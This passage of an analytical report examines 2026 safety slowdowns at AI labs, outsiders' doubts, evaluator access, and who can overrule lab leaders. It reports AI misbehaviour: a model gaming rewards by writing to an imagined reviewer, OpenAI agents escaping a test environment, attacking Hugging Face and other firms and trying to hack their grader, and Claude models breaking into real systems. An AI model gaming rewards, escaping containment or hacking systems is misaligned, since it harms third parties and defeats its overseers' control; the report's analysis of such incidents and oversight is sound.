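| Anthropic: release of Mythos | Its view that the model was too dangerous for the public | February to June | Sales of weaker models | Much of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic: changes to its training tasks | Tasks that rewarded cheating | About a month from April | Repairs to existing tasks | Lost work on new tasks |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that its Astra model could be a dangerous hacker | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and tests | "Significant costs and delays" |
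| Anthropic: risky tests and training | Its own models' break-ins | Up to several weeks in August | Most other work | No figure published |
| OpenAI: wide release of Astra | Probably the same signs of hacking ability | From September | Access for a limited group | Sales to everyone else |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No single incident | At least six weeks from November | Sales of existing models | Six weeks of its lead |
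| Anthropic: use of new models in capability research | Worry about AI that builds its own successors | 14 days for each model | Safety research, and older models | Two weeks without the newest model's help |

### Anthropic's slowdowns before the summer

Anthropic's longest slowdown began months before the public alarm of the summer. In October 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, he thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and called it too dangerous for the public. Despite the hold, an unauthorised group gained access to the model that same day.

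The delay was probably shorter than those dates suggest. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic undid three days of Mythos's training in February because the model had learned to cheat. It had started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Mythos was therefore still in training for part of the period that Amodei counted. Anthropic may have spent some of the remaining months on checks it would have made before selling any new model. Only the time beyond those checks is a safety slowdown, and Anthropic does not appear to have said how long it was.

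In April Anthropic also stopped all changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Staff were producing new tasks faster than the company could check them. Anthropic had also found that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide what it was doing. During the roughly month-long freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them.

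Anthropic's security team began a company-wide push in the same month. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic published these details on 31 August, after break-ins by its own models had given it a reason to look careful. Still, the engineers involved would know if the numbers were wrong, so the account is more credible than a general assurance.

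Outsiders did not know about the training freeze or the reassigned engineers at the time, so fear of losing external trust can hardly explain them. Conviction could explain them, but so could self-interest, since a company whose model weights are stolen loses much of what it sells. Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause in February, the same month the Mythos hold began, so a lab can evidently delay a model while weakening its formal promises.

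### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

In mid-July 2026, agents based on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the agents used a previously unknown bug to get out while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity exam. They also broke into systems at three other companies, which have not been named, according to Інше ТВ's *OpenAI сповільнила навчання нових ШІ-моделей після неочікуваного злому* (2026).

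Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident was a warning to every lab, even though it did little damage. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

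OpenAI first stopped running its models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each project before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. AFP reports that OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before it can continue developing such a model. This is the clearest case so far of a lab's written safety policy requiring a delay, although OpenAI wrote the policy and made the judgement that triggered it.

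On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold and that many projects involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

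OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, but it gave a figure only for monitoring. Automated checks now track how its models use tools, and teams must halt suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The checks add about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work they cover. If that work took 30 percent of a lab's research compute, monitoring would add 6 percent to the lab's research compute use, equal to the entire safety share that Anthropic published for July.

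#### Whether outsiders believed OpenAI

METR investigated the intrusion, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, but no outsider seems to have checked the pause. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge University, questioned whether the public could trust OpenAI to adopt effective safeguards without government control. Online commenters quoted by 刘 called the safety work a black box. Some suspected marketing, and others thought a lab could use "paused for safety" as an excuse for a training run that was going badly.

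That last suspicion is difficult to rule out, but if the slowdown was an excuse, it was a damaging one, because OpenAI told customers that its agents had attacked other companies and that its next model might be a serious hacking threat. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to keep going. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which disappointed investors, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion.

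A Financial Times report published just before OpenAI announced the pause did more to damage the announcement. The newspaper reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety. If the team's staff had only been moved, OpenAI could have shown this by publishing how many people did the work before and after the change.

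According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, by 12 September OpenAI had resumed training Astra and given a limited set of users access to it, while the largest run reportedly remained on hold. The limited release is weaker evidence of a slowdown than the paused training, because companies often release a product to a few customers first, especially when they are short of chips. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that two months later OpenAI was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, which suggests the changes outlasted the attention that followed the intrusion.

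#### Anthropic's August pause and the other labs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. An outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, with a new filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape.

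Meta also disclosed an incident in those weeks, according to Інше ТВ, but Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have announced pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, even though Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. These labs may have delayed projects without telling anyone, which would make sense if they worried more about their investors' reaction than about getting credit from the public.

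### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Amodei announced the delay to pretraining on 30 November 2026, in an essay that also proposed a federal law on advanced AI. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new model, Tech Trenches reports.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "More than a month" | At least six weeks, from November to January |
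| Reason | Protecting the model's weights from theft | Better security and better alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to Anthropic's business | A step that Congress and other labs could build on |

The two accounts are compatible on the length of the delay, since six weeks is more than a month, but the difference in the reasons they give matters more. Anthropic may have decided after October to use the time for alignment too, or it may have mentioned only theft to investors because theft threatens the value of their shares. A move "from November to January" could mean a delay of 32 to 91 days, and only the phrase "at least six weeks" rules out the shorter delays.

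The prospectus shows that Anthropic had made its decision by 26 October, so neither the stock market listing on 19 November nor the reaction to the essay could have caused it. The decision may well have come after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. If so, his September essay may itself have created a trust constraint, because staff who had read it would have found it hard to accept a chief executive who urged others to slow down and then trained the next model on schedule.

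Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect could be this small because rivals keep working, the delayed lab carries on with other research, and another lab might reach the dangerous capability first anyway. The estimate covers only time. If the delay stopped a foreign government from stealing the weights, it would have been worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

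#### The 14-day rule

Under its other new rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He argues that people need time to study a new model before a lab uses it to build the next one.

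The 14-day wait probably slowed Anthropic's research only a little, because its researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model speeds up research by 10 percent over the old one, doing without it for 14 days would set research back by 1.4 days. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would have a much larger effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models on 9 November, 48 days later. If a lab released models at that rate and each one advanced the frontier, a 60-day wait would mean it could never use its newest model for capability research.

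Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company seems to check the 14 days or see a log of the jobs that used the new model. The blogger compares Anthropic's embargo to a rule, written in capital letters, that the blogger's coding agent ignored. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's employees have to carry out the embargo and some of them would object if the company broke it. But they would have to notice first, and a capability researcher could describe a job as safety research without any colleague being able to tell.

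### Why outsiders doubted the calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay again raised the question of what a lab would do with extra time. In 2023, when a number of prominent people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, he thought slowing down was pointless because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as his proposed uses for the time. Most public critics doubted his motives or the feasibility of the plan, each for different reasons.

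#### Commercial interest

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case that the warnings are marketing. Anthropic's June proposal came three days after its confidential filing, Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. The blogger admits having no proof that anyone planned these dates.

Coincidence explains much of the pattern. If a company launches a model every 48 days, a random date has a more than 40 percent chance of falling within ten days of a launch, and counting fundraising events as well raises the chance further. The blogger's stronger point is that the products due that autumn still went on sale, while the delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see.

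OpenAI's call for restraint drew the same suspicion. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement asking every lab to promise that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches objects that the statement sets no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without these, nobody could show that a lab had broken the promise, so a lab risks little by making it.

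Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but thinks the company still benefits, because a safety-minded lab that builds powerful AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. On this view, Anthropic does harm by taking part in the race, and a six-week delay does not remove that harm.

#### Regulatory capture

Critics renewed Sacks's 2025 charge of regulatory capture after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules for labs with "armies of lawyers" would let established companies write the law and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but did not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

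A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October, also supports the charge. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only to prevent an imminent disaster that would cost more than $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after Politico reported on it, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state law.

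*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) takes a stricter position. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. thezvi agrees about the states and liability but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would have much force, since a determined lab could produce empty paperwork.

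The accusation of regulatory capture fits some of these proposals better than others. Rules that require companies to host an evaluator or commission tests favour large companies, because a small one pays nearly as much to comply. A waiting period holds back the labs with the strongest models and gives a weaker lab time to catch up, at least until that lab reaches the threshold itself. If Anthropic wanted a law mainly to protect its position, it would gain more from the testing rules than from the waiting period.

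#### Antitrust

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to delay their next models, prosecutors or customers could treat the agreement as a cartel. In August, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to slow down together. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support.

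Critics can fairly reply that the legal obstacle is convenient, because a lab gets credit for offering to slow down alongside its rivals while knowing that the law may prevent the deal. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and publishing the request with draft terms would make the offer more serious. The law does not stop a lab from slowing down alone. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

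#### China

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei's plan ends with an agreement that includes China, so it needs cooperation from two governments that objected to it.

Amodei answers that American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States can protect this lead by restricting chip exports. thezvi thinks the lead is larger still. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of the lead Amodei describes. But in September he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, which would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or chip restrictions held it back. The argument about China is therefore a serious objection to what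 Amodei wants the industry to do, but a weak one to what Anthropic has done.

### What share prices can show

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced the funds that track them to buy the stock, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 percent that morning, when the delay became a headline, but some traders would already have been buying in anticipation of the index change.

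Investors had also known about the delay for five weeks, because it was in the prospectus, so anyone who bought shares at the listing could take it into account. The news on 30 November was the delay's exact length, the 14-day rule, a hold on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and the proposed law. A jump in the price could reflect relief that the delay was only six weeks, or hope that new rules would burden smaller competitors. A fairer test would compare Anthropic with the other companies that MSCI added on the same day and check whether the gain lasted.

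The market reaction in September is even harder to interpret. Stocks dipped after Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed their shares. Other companies' shares might have fallen because investors feared the dangers the executives described, or because they expected labs to buy fewer chips. Neither explanation would show that investors would punish a particular lab for slowing down.

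### How outsiders could verify a slowdown

To confirm Anthropic's pretraining delay, an outsider would need to see the schedule and chip bookings from before the decision, find out what the chips were used for during the delay, and check in January whether the security and alignment work was finished when training began. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had access to the relevant records and permission to publish the result.

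Anthropic has given the most access so far. In October six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what was removed.

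Other evaluators have less access. Anthropic plans three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of a risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- Evaluators in the top tier, which only METR has reached, have access like an employee's and similar rights to publish.

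Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators cannot see model designs, partly because they may also work for other companies, and that Anthropic regards details of training and compute as commercial secrets. Those details are the best evidence that a training run started late. METR could still examine the records and publish only its conclusion, for example that the run was delayed by at least six weeks. Rivals would learn little from that beyond what Amodei has already announced.

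#### The independence of evaluators

Labs choose their own evaluators, and before October Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, CNA reports. METR responded by asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient even if it takes no money.

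Anthropic has proposed a stronger arrangement, a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to labs, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The aim is to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient reviewer. The system would bring the practice closer to banking, where officials work inside large banks to watch for dangerous risks. Amodei makes this comparison, which Anthropic admits is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its government examiners or send them home, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

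Having so few evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that something would go unreviewed. He is probably right about a general audit of Anthropic, but two or three people could check a single delay in a few days if they knew where to look.

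#### What a compute audit would add

An audit of a lab's chips could confirm some slowdowns without relying on what staff say. Pretraining a leading model occupies a large block of chips for a long time, so even a rough record of jobs would show whether it had begun. The 6-point error that Dean and Larsen estimate is small enough for this. The same record would show whether the lab had used the idle chips for other capability research, so outsiders could see how much it gave up.

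A total of the chips used would be almost useless for checking the 14-day rule. The chips would be just as busy whether researchers used the new model or the old one, so an auditor would need logs of which model each job called and what the job was for. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning would be somewhat easier to check. Auditors could see that the largest run was waiting, but they would have to inspect many smaller jobs to learn whether OpenAI had moved the same training into them. No lab appears to have let an outsider audit its chips to confirm a slowdown.

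### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and leaders of six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon and others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

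- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems by accident.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

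The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each lab can again choose who examines it and how. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might later become law.

The outside audits could still make some safety investment more credible. If an auditor reported that OpenAI's monitoring worked, outsiders would not have to rely on the company's own account of its spending after the intrusion. They could also compare six companies, including Meta and xAI, which have revealed much less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The board committee gives staff another place to take complaints, although a committee that meets a few times a year would depend on others to tell it what was wrong.

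Because the Accord sets no limit on speed, its audits would do little to confirm a slowdown. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain what it could do.

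## Who can overrule a lab's leaders, and where the single-decision-maker model fails

Under the White House Accord, a committee of each company's board is supposed to make sure that managers fix safety problems. That works only if directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried something harder in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but he was back in charge four days later.

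### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, so its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the nonprofit's control as undisputed, and also describes caps on what investors and employees could earn and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit.

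On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) and that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there.

Sutskever had prepared much of the case against Altman. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post about the transcript of his nearly ten-hour testimony in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, describes the 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In the memo's opening line, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Asked in the deposition what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati,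 the chief technology officer. Helen Toner, another director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, prompted the board's decision to fire Altman. Some outsiders had assumed that Sutskever had seen something dangerous, because he led research on controlling very powerful AI. Musk asked publicly what had scared him "enough to want to fire" Altman (Fortune, 2023). The breakdown in trust still mattered for safety, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about it, even if no particular model worries them.

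By Monday, according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023), the board had replaced its first interim chief executive, Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, and Microsoft had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. On Monday, OpenAI's staff also sent the directors a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

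#### Why the threat worked

Nobody outvoted the board, and it could have refused the staff's demands, but it would then have controlled a company with almost no employees. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody at OpenAI, which made their threat to leave believable. They could expect to keep their colleagues, their salaries and access to a large supply of chips. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for work separately, and many would probably have hesitated.

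Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the company's collapse would have made the shares worthless. An employee could therefore have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their savings, or anger at a board that had explained very little, and we can't tell which from the letter. However, recent recruits had few shares to sell, and since over 90 percent of staff signed, many of these recruits must have signed too.

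The directors seem to have misjudged how employees would react. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way about Sam Altman's dismissal.

In the November 2023 crisis, staff trust constrained OpenAI's board. Employees trusted Altman, while the directors, who had more information about his conduct, did not. By threatening to leave, employees can restrain a reckless leader, but they can also protect a leader from the only people with formal authority over that leader. After the crisis, any OpenAI director who considered removing Altman over a safety dispute had to expect employees to threaten to leave again.

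### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, divided control of their company among several groups. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That duty makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay but does not oblige them to order one. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares.

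| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
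| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The seven founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of ownership. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founder holdings totaling about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the $83 listing price, based on the shares then outstanding, which implies about 13 billion shares. The founders therefore own no more than about 13 percent of the company. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually decide an ordinary shareholder vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the other shareholders.

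Founder control was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founder share in the first. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that public shareholders can never outvote the founders while the arrangement lasts, and that it ends about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain at the company. Libnanews, a news site that examined the final prospectus, gives the period as 90 days followed by 450 more, or about a year and a half. The Los Angeles Times worked from the preliminary prospectus, so Anthropic may have changed the terms between the two versions.

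On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founder share makes business pressure easier to resist, because investors can't vote him out for a delay. But they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make Anthropic's employees poorer, so investors can put pressure on the founders through their staff.

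#### The Trust and its limits

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, who hold no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust should help directors balance profit and public benefit when their decisions have consequences far outside the company. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

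Anthropic's trustees have been slow to use their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) reports that by early October the Trust had chosen three directors and had left a fourth seat empty since May. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. If the Trust's directors had voted to delay a training run and the other three had voted against it, the chief executive could have broken the tie. The trustees could not count on a majority until they filled the empty seat.

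The trustees' authority is also limited. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a Harvard paper that reached a similar conclusion before the founder share existed. After going through the October prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders can now overrule the Trust if employees join them. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees its role as good governance rather than AI safety.

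The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* To judge whether a model is dangerous, they would depend on what staff and outside evaluators tell them. It is also unclear whether the board would decide on the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that the decision must go to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to pick the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

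If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, as OpenAI's directors did in Altman, they could install directors who would dismiss him. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten mass resignation to get Altman back, but Anthropic's staff could get the same result by voting. If the founders can't act alone and employees sided with the trustees, the dismissal would stand. The founders would therefore need employees' trust most in a dispute with the trustees, who are meant to supervise them.

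This arrangement gives employees less power over founders who want to go too fast. Employees can help the founders defeat the trustees but can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters. If employees want a longer delay and the founders refuse, they can only argue, work less hard or leave, like staff at any other lab.

#### What employees' shares are worth as leverage

Anthropic employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so a wealthy early employee who has pledged a lot has more say than a new safety researcher who has pledged nothing. The rule probably favours people who joined for the mission. But many of those people also chose to work for Anthropic's founders, and may be the least inclined to vote against them.

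Employees whose shares are worth millions can afford to resign on principle, provided they can sell the shares. In 2025 Anthropic let employees with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. At the listing price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion with all employee options counted, 24 times the 2025 valuation. Shares worth $1 million in 2025 could therefore have been worth over $20 million by November 2026, before dilution from new shares issued in between.

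Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. Anyone who resigns before then and publicly accuses the company of recklessness could lower the price of shares they cannot yet sell. If money keeps worried staff quiet, protests and departures should become more common once the restriction ends. If they do not, loyalty or agreement with the leaders would be a better explanation for the silence.

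### Control at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 percent stake and the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms with California's attorney general, who would have grounds to object if the company ignored them.

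Altman, or someone he designates, still makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. But the old nonprofit board also had complete legal control, and it lost because the staff would not accept its decision to fire Altman. The committee would find a veto easier to enforce than a dismissal, since employees may care much less about one delayed model than about who runs the company.

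The formal position is simpler at Meta and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, so other shareholders can embarrass him but cannot overrule him. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A lawsuit filed in Delaware in October 2026 challenges a change to Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

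xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and SpaceX's own listing left power concentrated with Musk. A researcher at xAI who wants a slowdown has to persuade one man, or someone he listens to. At Anthropic, the same researcher might find a sympathetic co-founder, though that co-founder would need three others to win a vote. Google DeepMind is a unit of a larger company, so its leaders can ask for a delay but Google's management can refuse it.

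### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The US government overruled a lab's leaders on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, notes that a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

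The government was concerned that the models could help hackers. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, for the same reason. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. He called this "not our preferred long term model" but, after the order against Anthropic, he went along with it without being ordered to.

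Staff, customers and investors can make a release more expensive, but only the government could take products off the market within days. Anthropic did not choose the withdrawal, so it was not a safety slowdown on the company's part and does not show how much the company would give up voluntarily. The withdrawal also hurt organizations that had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology startup, sued the government over the bans and called the harm to its business existential, and the National Security Agency reportedly lost its access to Mythos.

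Personal relations shaped the negotiations. Administration officials reportedly found Amodei "too difficult to talk to", so another co-founder, Tom Brown, replaced him in White House meetings. Trump said he had considered Anthropic a national security threat until he spoke to Amodei at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart". The two reports differ on Amodei's effect on officials, but in both, the government's trust depended on who represented the company, while its models and safety practices stayed the same.

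Courts can in turn overrule the government, though slowly. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic had operated under that label for months before the ruling.

### Six episodes as a test

Under the unitary-actor model, people in a lab may disagree, but their disagreements rarely affect what the lab does. The table compares two accounts to test this. In the unitary account, a lab's one aim is to keep growing and stay among the leaders. The other account, in the spirit of Allison's bureaucratic politics model, predicts outcomes from what different people want and who can block or punish a decision.

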